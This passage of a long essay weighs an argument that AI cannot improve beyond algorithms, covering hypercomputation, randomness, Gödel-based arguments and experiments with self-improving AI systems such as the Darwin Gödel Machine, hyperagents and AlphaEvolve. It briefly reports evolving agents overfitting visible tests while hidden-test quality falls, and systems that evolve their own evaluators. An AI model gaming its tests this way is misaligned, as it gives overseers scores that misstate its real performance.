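Premise 4 is that the non-algorithmic order behind the laws of nature can always yield stronger seeds, and premise 5 is that an AI can use only algorithms. Benjayk did not explain how anyone could detect this order. The main candidates for it are a physical process that no program can reproduce, chance, human insight, and an order beneath the laws of nature that physics has not described.

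### An uncomputable physical process

Hypercomputation means computing something that no Turing machine can compute. A program with access to a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program halts, would do this.

Such an oracle would be a great help in choosing seeds. For example, it could compare any two programs by Moser and colleagues' score, which depends on whether a program eventually outputs 1. It cannot recognise every predictor by itself, because a predictor has to return a guess after every string of bits, and there are infinitely many strings to check. But a program with the oracle can search for a string on which a candidate never returns a guess, and a second oracle, which decides halting for programs that use the first, can determine whether this search ever ends.

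Someone with the second oracle could list all the predictors and nothing else. The *n*th seed could then combine the first *n* predictors on the list the way the follower does. Every seed would be an ordinary program, and the series would eventually learn every sequence that any predictor can learn. Claim (b), which fails for every closed program that prints only predictors, would hold for this series. So if people could use such an oracle, premise 4 would be true for predictors.

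The original Church–Turing thesis does not rule this out, because it concerns what people can work out by following exact rules. The physical Church–Turing thesis concerns what nature can do. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three versions:

- Modest: a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computer computes.
- Bold: a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any required accuracy.
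- Super-bold: programs can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable.

It would not help benjayk if only the super-bold version failed. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory already violates it, since no program can decide in every case whether the computer will halt. Calude, Campbell and colleagues give an example from the physics of heat in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*. For a certain family of starting temperatures in an infinite slab, no program can always decide whether the standard formula gives a finite temperature at a later time. But the difficult cases involve starting temperatures that may be infinite at some point, so nobody could find the answers by heating a real slab.

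Other proposals would violate the modest version, including one described by Copeland and Shagrir that relies on general relativity. In some possible spacetimes, a computer can run forever while only an hour passes for an observer who can receive its signals. The observer writes down 0, for "never halts", and sends the computer a program to run. The computer sends a signal back only if the program halts, in which case the observer changes the 0 to a 1. After an hour, the observer has the correct answer. Some researchers think a huge, slowly rotating black hole could provide the right conditions. Critics reply that the signal might arrive with enough energy to destroy the observer, and that an endless calculation may need unlimited matter for its memory. Supporters have proposed solutions to both problems.

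Quantum mechanics offers another possibility. Nielsen, in *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics*, defines a quantity whose value in state number *x* is 1 if program *x* halts and 0 if it doesn't. Mathematically, it is as legitimate as any other measurable quantity in quantum theory. Either some of these quantities cannot be measured even in principle, or an experiment could solve the halting problem. Nielsen thinks the first is more likely. In another of his examples, the answers to the halting problem are the binary digits of a number that controls how far a particle's spin rotates, but the slightest disturbance ruins them. Reading the hundredth digit would require an accuracy of about one part in 10³⁰.

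*Practical intractability* (2012) argues that the aims of hypercomputation conflict with current physics once stated precisely. Copeland and Shagrir are more cautious and regard all three versions of the thesis as open empirical questions.

### Is there a strongest oracle?

Some critics argue that hypercomputation contradicts itself, because the diagonal argument would apply to any machine that solved the halting problem. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, reply that a contradiction arises only if machines of some type can solve the halting problem for their own type. A machine with a halting oracle can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, but not for machines with that oracle. A more powerful oracle can do that, but machines that use it have a halting problem they can't solve, and so on without end.

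Ord and Kieu test this on an imaginary machine that takes half a second over its first step, a quarter over its second, an eighth over its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in one second. The machine simulates a program and marks a special square on its tape if the program halts. Another machine of this type cannot do the opposite, marking its square exactly when the first machine leaves its own blank. It would have to complete infinitely many steps to find out that the square stays blank, and would then have no step left in which to make the mark.

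Theoretical neural networks whose connection strengths have infinitely many digits are a partial exception. For every function from whole numbers to whole numbers, some network of this kind can compute it, so no other type of machine can compute one that none of these networks can. But there are too many of these networks to give each its own whole number, so no single network can be universal, that is, able to imitate any other when given its number as input.

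If benjayk's non-algorithmic source of order is any particular oracle, it can supply ever stronger ordinary programs. But for any machine that uses the oracle there is a stronger one, just as there is for any ordinary program.

### Could observations reveal an oracle?

Suppose somebody finds a box that seems to determine whether programs halt. In *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, Leshem reports the physicist David Deutsch's objection that no experiment could show that the box does something uncomputable. Any experiment produces finitely many digits, and for any finite list of digits there is a program that prints it.

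Leshem considers a more lenient test, in which a program reads the box's answers one by one and after each outputs a guess about whether the box is printing a particular uncomputable sequence. The guess may change, as long as it is right from some point on. Leshem proves that no program can pass even this test for every possible box.

The reason is that such a test would make the sequence computable. Suppose the test always accepts the true sequence from the thousandth bit on. Another program could check longer and longer strings and keep only those that the test accepts at every length from 1,000 bits upwards. Every string with a wrong bit would eventually drop out, because otherwise the test would accept some false sequence forever. The program could read off each bit of the true sequence as soon as all the remaining strings agreed on it.

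Nielsen suggests treating the box like any other proposed law of nature. Physicists would run many programs for a long time and check that the box had predicted every one that halted. After enough successes, they could postulate that the box solves the halting problem. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) adds that finite tests cannot prove an ordinary computer correct on every input either.

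But an ordinary program could pass Nielsen's test by running each program for a year and guessing "never halts" for any still running. It would be wrong only about programs that halt after more than a year. Physicists could detect these errors by running programs for longer, but they would miss the errors of a version that ran programs for longer than they did. Engineers can at least examine an ordinary computer's design and prove that it carries out the right steps. For the box, a well-supported physical theory would have to play that role.

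### What random choices can and cannot compute

Randomness is much easier to find than an oracle, although Copeland and Shagrir consider it an open question whether nature contains a genuinely random source that could produce bits forever. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved a limit on what such a source could add. If a program that tosses coins has any positive chance of printing a particular endless sequence, a program that tosses none can print it too.

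Rumyantsev and Shen give a short proof in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (2013). Suppose the coin-tossing program has a 40% chance of printing the sequence. Its chance of printing the first *n* bits correctly is higher, but falls towards 40% as *n* grows. An ordinary program can therefore start with a stretch long enough for this chance to be below 60%. The chance of printing that stretch followed by the right next bit is at least 40%, which leaves less than 20% for the wrong bit. The ordinary program simulates more and more coin tosses until it finds a next bit whose chance exceeds 30%, prints that bit, and repeats. *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) notes that the theorem also holds for machines with an oracle, so adding coins to an oracle does not help to produce a particular sequence either.

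Random choices can help when many answers will do. For example, storing almost any long series of coin tosses raises a successor's complexity above the logarithmic bound. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes finite sets of coloured tiles that can cover an endless floor with matching edges, but only in patterns that no program can compute. For some of these sets, rolling dice can easily produce such a pattern.

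Rumyantsev and Shen use a puzzle about fireworks to explain another example. A customer wants either to take home a good firework or to catch the shop selling a bad one, but testing a firework destroys it. The customer picks a random number from 0 to 99, tests that many fireworks, and takes the next one home if they all work. The customer fails only if the firework taken home is the first bad one, and the chance of that is at most 1%.

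A program can use the same strategy to outgrow another program that may get stuck. It runs the other program on a randomly chosen number of inputs while printing zeros, then runs it on one more input and prints a number larger than the answer. It fails only if the other program gets stuck on that last input. A coin-tossing program that does this for all programs in parallel, with ever smaller chances of failure, will very probably print a list of numbers that no computable function stays above. No program without coins can do that, but the coin-tossing program does not discover which programs get stuck.

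### Levin's argument about useful information

Levin's work explains why complexity from coin tosses is usually no help with a specific mathematical problem. The mutual information between two strings,

I(*x* : *y*) = K(*x*) + K(*y*) − K(*x*, *y*),

is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. Two copies of a random million-bit string share about a million bits, while two independent random strings share almost none.

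As with the data-processing inequality, a program that processes *x* can increase this information by at most a small constant, and random changes to *x* are very unlikely to increase it much. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, which first appeared in 1984, compares this to torturing an uninformed witness, which cannot reveal anything about the crime.

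The mathematician Gregory Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts if coin tosses supply its program. The first *n* binary digits of Ω are enough to decide halting for every program of up to *n* bits. To do this, a machine runs all programs in parallel and adds 2⁻ˡ to a total whenever a program of *l* bits halts. Once the total reaches the number given by those *n* digits, no further program of up to *n* bits can halt, because that would push the total above Ω.

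A random string of any length has at most about a 2⁻ᵏ chance of containing *k* bits of information about Ω, or about one in a billion for 30 bits. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce the predictor described earlier that learns every sequence with K up to 1,000, because its code contains a 1,001-bit number that coin tosses have about one chance in 10³⁰¹ of producing.

Levin uses this to close a loophole in Gödel's theorem. No program can list a consistent set of axioms that settles every question in arithmetic, but infinitely many such sets exist, so chance might produce one. Levin describes an artificial theory for which this works. A program lists pairs of axioms, and choosing one from each pair at random completes the theory with 99% probability. For arithmetic, he proves that any complete set must contain almost all the information in the first *n* digits of Ω, for every *n*. The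 chance of correctly settling even the *n*-bit questions is therefore close to 2⁻ⁿ.

### Chaitin's model of evolution

Benjayk might reply that nature does not rely on chance alone, because evolution selects among random changes. Chaitin modeled this process mathematically. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) explains that each organism in his model is a program containing a lower bound for Ω. A mutation is a random program that takes the current organism and writes a new one. If the new bound is higher but still below Ω, the new organism replaces the old.

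For example, a mutation might add 1/2ᵏ to the bound. Writing *k* takes only about log₂ *k* bits, so the instruction is short even if *k* is large, and coin tosses will produce it fairly soon. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Chaitin proved that evolution can be expected to reach *n* bits of complexity after a number of mutations proportional to *n*²(log *n*)². For *n* = 1,000, this is about 10⁸, apart from a constant factor, compared with about 10³⁰¹ attempts if the bits were picked blindly.

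However, *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) points out that the model needs an oracle to discard mutations that never finish and bounds that are too high. The random mutations contain almost no information about Ω, so nearly all of it comes from the oracle's answers. The model shows how well the kind of source in premise 4 could work, but it assumes that such a source exists.

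*Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) reports experiments on artificial and biological examples in which mutations generated by programs led to faster adaptation than uniformly random ones. This supports Chaitin's idea of a mutation but does not test the oracle. Real selection doesn't need an oracle, because an organism whose development never finishes dies without offspring. The paper also mentions a proof that no system with computable dynamics can achieve "open-ended evolution" under a particular definition of the term. As with Hegelich and colleagues' theorem, the result matters only to people who accept the definition.

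### Human insight and Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel expressed a hope close to benjayk's view. Levin quotes him as suggesting that new axioms keep becoming evident to mathematicians, and that "a machine cannot imitate" this. If he was right, people could keep supplying stronger axioms, and perhaps stronger seeds, that no program could find.

The philosopher John Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove from Gödel's theorem that the human mind is not a program. As IAI's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* explains, every suitable system of axioms S has a "Gödel sentence", which is true exactly when S cannot prove it. If S proves only truths, it cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas thought that a person could see this, whereas a machine that reasoned by the rules of S could not. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives Penrose's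 version, which applies to an imagined mathematician as follows:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures all of her reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which adds to F the assumption that she is F.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ cannot prove this sentence, although she has just worked it out by using only F and the added assumption. So F does not capture her reasoning after all.

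The standard objection is to step 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency as the first problem for Lucas's version too. Gödel's theorem shows that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and F itself can prove this conditional statement. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. People have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

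So if the mathematician is a program, either she sometimes reasons incorrectly, or she can't know both which program she is and that it is sound. Neither possibility is absurd, and Reinhardt's theorem gives the same result for idealised mechanical reasoners.

Turing made a related reply, observing that Gödel's theorem applies to machines that never make mistakes, but that intelligence doesn't require this. Calude and colleagues object that a machine that tosses coins can make mistakes but, by the 1956 theorem, still computes nothing new. This seems to miss Turing's point, which was that people make mistakes too, so Gödel's theorem does not show that they have a power machines lack. He was not claiming that mistakes give a machine extra powers.

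*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* raises the possibility of giving each halting question to a different mathematician, who would invent a method for that question alone, so no general method would be needed. But each question can also be answered by a simple program, since either "print yes" or "print no" is correct. The hard part is choosing the correct program every time, and nobody has shown that mathematicians could do that.

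According to Koellner, Gödel concluded from his theorems only that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that the mind can never prove. Benjayk needs the first to be true, but Gödel's theorems are consistent with the second. Even a sound version of Penrose's argument would not explain what makes human insight possible. Penrose proposes that the brain uses undiscovered, uncomputable physics on the border between classical and quantum theory.

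### An order beneath the laws of nature

Benjayk proposes an order from which the laws of nature arise. In the comments on *AI is not enough*, benjayk accepted "God" as a name for this source, though not as a separate being. Benjayk conceded that known laws must describe the brain quite closely, because people would otherwise have noticed the difference, but thought some crucial part of the brain's behaviour might still follow no law.

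Benjayk objected that any algorithm underlying the laws of nature would be arbitrary. But a non-algorithmic order seems no less arbitrary, since one can still ask why nature has that order and not another.

Penrose offered a different argument for non-algorithmic laws. If an algorithm determined the whole history of the universe, a person could calculate what they were about to do and then do something else, which would contradict the algorithm. Calude and colleagues reply that nobody could finish the calculation in time. A machine that could always predict a computer's result before the computer reached it would also have to predict its own results before reaching them, which is impossible. So the laws can be algorithmic even if people cannot use them to predict their own next action.

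Levin's work suggests a more general reason for doubt. When scientists explain a complicated process, they reduce it to simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random. Neither kind can create a significant amount of information about a specific mathematical target. If a complicated process did, the information would have to come from some elementary process that nobody could explain any further. Levin concedes that such sources "cannot be ruled out", but he proposes to assume that there are none, much as physicists assume that no engine can draw power from uniform heat.

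His assumption, the Independence Postulate, is that

I(X : Y) < *k* + *n* + *c*

where X is a sequence that a mathematical statement of *n* bits defines, Y is a sequence that anyone can locate in the physical world by following *k* bits of instructions, and *c* is a small constant. For example, Y could be the contents of every mathematical publication, and X a list of all true statements of arithmetic up to a certain length. Both may be enormous, but the postulate implies that the publications contain very little information about the list as a whole.

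Benjayk's order would have to violate this postulate to supply information of this kind. If it acts only through computable laws and chance, it supplies nothing that a program with a source of random bits lacks. Otherwise, some events should depart from the known laws, or some random-looking events should have a hidden mathematical pattern. Repeated observations of such a pattern, in experiments designed to exclude fraud and ordinary computation, would be evidence for the order. The success of computable laws wherever physicists can test them is evidence against it, as would be an accurate simulation of a brain that reasoned as well as the original. None of this evidence would be conclusive, because the order might act only rarely.

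### What the conclusion needs

For benjayk's conclusion to follow, all of these must be true:

1. The source exists.
2. It yields stronger seeds reliably, not just now and then.
3. People can receive what it yields.
4. Machines cannot.

A non-algorithmic source would have to supply better seeds reliably, because random search also makes occasional lucky guesses. If a program can check that a new seed is better, another program can find such a seed by trying every possible text, given enough time. The source could then save time, perhaps an enormous amount, but would not reach anything beyond algorithms in principle. If no program can check the seed, people have to trust the source or judge the seed by some non-algorithmic means of their own.

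The third condition excludes some of the physical proposals. A process inside a distant black hole might be uncomputable without helping anyone write a program. Toby Ord's survey *Hypercomputation* distinguishes universes without hypercomputation from those where it exists but no one can harness it. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini similarly argues in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* that an uncomputable process refutes the thesis only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values they want, and that no proposed example has been shown to meet this requirement.

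The third and fourth conditions are also hard to satisfy together. If people can question a physical oracle and read its answers, so can a computer with a suitable instrument. The relativistic design, for example, consists of two machines that exchange signals. A computer can also get random bits by reading a Geiger counter or amplifying the electrical noise in its own circuits. Copeland thinks that a computer with a random element *computes* the uncomputable sequence it prints, and Shagrir thinks that it does not, but the machine can use the bits either way.

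A defender of benjayk could argue that a non-algorithmic order might be active everywhere and still affect people more than computers. Engineers design digital circuits to resist small disturbances, so a slight change in voltage leaves a 0 as a 0, whereas a brain might amplify faint influences that a chip suppresses. But digital circuits are only one kind of circuit, and an engineer could connect the chip to a device that amplifies the same influences. If only living tissue responded to them, the device could contain living tissue.

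The fourth condition therefore seems to require a source available to minds but not to any artificial instrument, whatever its materials. Nothing in uncomputable physics, chance or Gödel's theorem supports such a restriction. Levin's postulate makes no exception for people either, since it covers every sequence in the physical world, including those that mathematicians write.

Even if a source reached only people, an AI could still access it by asking them. Premise 5 therefore holds only for an AI with no sensors, no random bits and nobody to talk to.

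## What do AI systems that improve AI show so far?

None of the language-model systems that researchers have built to improve AI is closed, because they all make random choices and most depend on tests that people wrote. What such a system shows about bootstrapping depends on which parts stay fixed, which change and what comes in from outside.

### Tests in place of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful, which is rarely possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system, the DGM, works on coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. It starts with one agent and repeats these steps:

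1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes a new version of its code that includes the feature.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well on those.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

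This gate rejects only agents that no longer work. A low score makes the system less likely to pick an agent as a parent, but never rules it out. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. A gate that accepted only higher scores would have cut off that lineage. Zhang and colleagues also tried the system without an archive, so that each agent had to build on the latest working one. A single bad change then made every later improvement harder.

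Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained practical new features, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and attempting a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt.

The language models never changed, so the whole gain came from using them better. Much of the gain carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the final agent solved 59.5%. The gain carried over less evenly between tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. But the best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

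Being better at coding does not necessarily make an agent better at improving agents, although the DGM assumes it does. To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the starting agent made every modification. Progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents in the normal version had become better at making improvements.

People supplied the DGM's starting agent, its tests and the rules for choosing parent agents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts the agents' code and the archive as what changes, and treats the language model, the software projects and the test results as outside resources. The language model writes every modification, so its ability limits what the DGM can do, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They leave open whether more rounds would have raised the scores further, and a single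 SWE-bench run already took about two weeks.

### Can the method of improvement improve?

In the DGM, a fixed procedure written by people turns the test results into an instruction about what to change next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

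On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot. They outperformed it more clearly on tasks where getting better doesn't improve an agent's programming. In one such task, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The hyperagents' median accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, while the original DGM's stayed at 0%. A human-written reviewing program scored 63%.

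The starting score of 0% is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise came from learning the right one. The DGM reached 59% after people rewrote its fixed procedure for this task, and the gap between that and the hyperagents' 71% was not statistically significant. This is evidence that hyperagents can do without human help roughly what the DGM does with it.

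In a transfer experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and on a robotics task, and had them improve an agent for a new task, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and allowed it 50 attempts.

| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median gain in accuracy |
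|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Evolved | 10 points |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points |

Almost all the benefit came from the evolved meta agents. They had developed ways to track scores across generations, and they kept notes on what had worked. According to one note, an earlier change had over-corrected, so the reviewer was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The next modification made the acceptance criteria stricter.

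This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can get better at improving AI systems. But the grading agents also started at zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so a meta agent that had learned to fix this problem would gain a lot at once. In a longer run, the original hyperagent had 200 rounds, and its meta agent was free to change. It reached 61%, compared with 64% for hyperagents that had evolved on the earlier tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave a head start, but it may not have led to a higher final score.

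The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed in these experiments. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents was fixed too. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Other successors of the DGM changed how the system chooses among agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent with a poor score of its own can therefore rank highly if its descendants do well. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the programs that evaluate the agents alongside the agents. This makes a rising score harder to interpret, because the standard may have become easier to meet.

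### AlphaEvolve and its effect on its own models

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its users give it, provided that another program can score the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people supply instructions for the task, a first version of the code and an evaluator, which is the program that does the scoring. Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps the best ones as material for later proposals. Only the collection of programs changes, because the models do not train on the problem (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026).

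According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method from 1969. The new method also works for complex numbers. Larger tables can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block can be split the same way, so the saving grows to about 10% of the multiplications for tables with 1,024 rows and columns. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve worked on 54 table sizes in all, matching the best known method for 38 and beating it for 14.

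Work on this problem also shows how a fast test and a strict one can work together as a gate. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that lets two *N* × *N* tables be multiplied in roughly *N* to the power ω steps. Nobody knows its exact value, but a computer search can find upper bounds for it. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrites the search program, and each version runs for about five hours, starting from the best point its parent found. These runs use ordinary rounded arithmetic, so a small error could make a bound look better than it is. A separate program therefore repeats the final calculation in exact fractions and rounds only in the direction that keeps the bound valid.

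AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that runs it. Google DeepMind says that it made one step of the training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. So an AI system did speed up the making of its own successor, but only slightly, because that step takes up about a twentieth of the training time. Halving the remaining training time would take 69 more savings of 1%. Faster training also doesn't make the model more intelligent unless somebody uses the saved time to improve it.

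A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of Google's next AI chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for managing a cache, a small, fast store of data, where similar work had taken people months. These are the company's own figures. This loop of improvement depends on chip factories, data centres and the engineers who decide which proposals to adopt, so the results are evidence about AI development, not about what a seed could do alone.

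### What evolving programs gain

You cannot tell from a final score whether a system has found a new method or only adjusted an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems that work much like AlphaEvolve. In each run, the system made 100 attempts to improve a program for a mathematics or competitive programming task.

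Most attempts did not contribute to the best program, which in a typical run was only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. The models most often adjusted a number, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

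The competitive programming tasks also have hidden tests, which show whether a higher score means a better program. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs on these tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their gains on the visible tests did not carry over. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its visible score had improved. The second system's result is a practical example of a gate's test score rising while the true score falls, which a theorem described earlier allows.

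These results don't rule out long chains of improvement, because the runs were short and the models stayed fixed. But a process that takes a hundred attempts to find four useful steps is mostly search, and the search works only because the evaluator can detect the few attempts that succeed.

### Models that judge their own answers

Some researchers have removed the evaluator. "Closed loop" can be misleading, because it often means only that people do not intervene. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process without continuous human supervision, but allows teacher models, automatic checkers and other outside parts.

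Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. Their models received puzzles without answers and had to produce everything else themselves. In each puzzle, every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. If Ann says, "Bob and I are both knaves", she must be lying, so she is a knave and Bob is a knight.

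In the simplest method, a model writes several solutions to each puzzle and judges each one several times. A solution counts as good if the model judges it correct at least a set share of the time, such as 60%, and as bad if the model judges it wrong at least that often. The method discards the rest. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the good ones and less likely to write solutions like the bad ones. In a second method, the model also revises solutions it has judged wrong, and learns from the cases where it judges the revision correct.

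For comparison, Qi and colleagues trained the same models with judgements based on the correct answers. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each model solved. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

| Model size | Before training | Own judgements | Own judgements and revisions | Correct answers |
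|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The smallest model judged solutions too poorly to learn much from its own judgements, and its revisions often made correct solutions wrong. The largest model almost matched the result of training with correct answers. But the column for own judgements shows the best result from four thresholds. The largest model did not improve with the strictest threshold, and without the correct answers there is no direct way to tell which threshold is best.

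Repeating the process helped less each time. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and then 44.1%. Training on easy puzzles and then harder ones raised the best result to 44.8%, but the same two stages of training with correct answers raised it to 53.3%. On puzzles with six to eight people, the model solved about 21% after judging its own answers in both stages and 28% after training with correct answers in both.

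Qi and colleagues also let the models attempt each puzzle 32 times. Training on their own judgements made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but hardly changed the chance that at least one of the 32 would. The models had mostly become more reliable at giving answers they could already find. The gains were smaller on ordinary maths problems, perhaps because the models find it harder to judge solutions to more open-ended problems. On one set, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4%.

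Zhang and colleagues, whose proposed threshold for self-improving models follows von Neumann's, find the same pattern in earlier studies. Most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and models that revise their reasoning without outside feedback often make it worse. Models that train on earlier models' output can also lose variety, as in Zenil and colleagues' calculation about copying from samples. Researchers call this loss model collapse. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues judged that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The transfer experiment with hyperagents is the strongest evidence against that view, although it took place in a laboratory.

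### What the puzzles say about a closed seed

Of these experiments, the puzzles come closest to testing a closed seed. But they don't show that a closed seed must stop improving, because the correct answers need not come from outside. Eight people can be knights or knaves in only 256 combinations, and a few lines of code can check each one against what the people say. A seed that included those lines could find the answers itself. So the gap between the last two columns of the table measures the value of a reliable gate, not of new information.

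The logarithmic bound on what a closed program can add to itself doesn't explain the levelling off either. At 16 bits per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model takes up 192 billion bits, while the rules of the puzzles fit into a paragraph. The model had more than enough information to solve every puzzle but lacked a reliable way to turn it into correct answers.

Most of the information in a language model's weights came from human writing, so even if one improved itself for years without help, this would not show that a small starting algorithm could do the same. AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, is better evidence about what a small starting algorithm can do, but only for tasks where a program can tell who has won.

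### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind these figures, so a mistake the models share could affect both the work and its measurement.

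How much AI speeds up research depends on more than its share of the work. Suppose research consists of tasks that must follow one another, and AI finishes 26% of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. Research would then take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The increase is smaller if experiments have to wait for chips. It could be larger if AI also makes the supervisors faster or carries out projects nobody would otherwise have attempted.

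Some of the work that AI takes over is finding better human data. Craw4LLM predicts how useful a web page will be for training before deciding whether to download it. It achieved more than 95% of the performance of an ideal selection after visiting 21% of the pages. A company can use this method to get a better model, but an algorithm that has to improve without outside data can't, because it has no web to search.

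### Do improvements get harder to find?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that a mind cannot become much more intelligent on its own, because intelligence depends on the body, surroundings and culture in which it develops. A human brain that grew up without other people would achieve little. He added that scientists already improve their own tools, yet science needs ever more people and money to keep progressing at a steady rate. He expected self-improving AI to face similar obstacles.

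Yudkowsky replied the same year that a chimpanzee raised among people does not learn to do science, so the design of the brain matters as well as its surroundings. He also argued that science has improved its instruments but not scientists' brains, so its record does not show what would happen if the researchers themselves kept getting better.

The experiments support part of each position. The coding agents depended heavily on an environment that returned test results, as Chollet would expect, and the models that judged themselves soon levelled off. But the hyperagents changed the part of the system that does the improving, and this produced real gains, though nobody has yet shown that they continue for long.

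Thorstad developed the point about rising effort using Moore's law, the decades-long trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. He cites an estimate that keeping up this pace came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, a fixed number of researchers will make slower and slower progress. He also observes that large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance, so fast growth in hardware need not mean fast growth in intelligence.

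But the number of researchers would not stay fixed if AI did the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Their model depends on a number *r*. When the total research done so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times. If AI does all the research, more efficient software means more research on the same chips, and each doubling of the total takes

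2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the one before.

With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. All the doublings together then take less than eight times as long as the first, so the model predicts infinite growth by a fixed date and must stop being accurate before then. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Growth keeps slowing but never reaches a ceiling, so ideas can get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, without limiting how far improvement can go.

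Eth and Davidson think *r* is probably above 1, but their estimate is uncertain, and a small error could mean that it is below 1. The model also assumes that additional AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. If every new idea needs a large training run, extra researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips.

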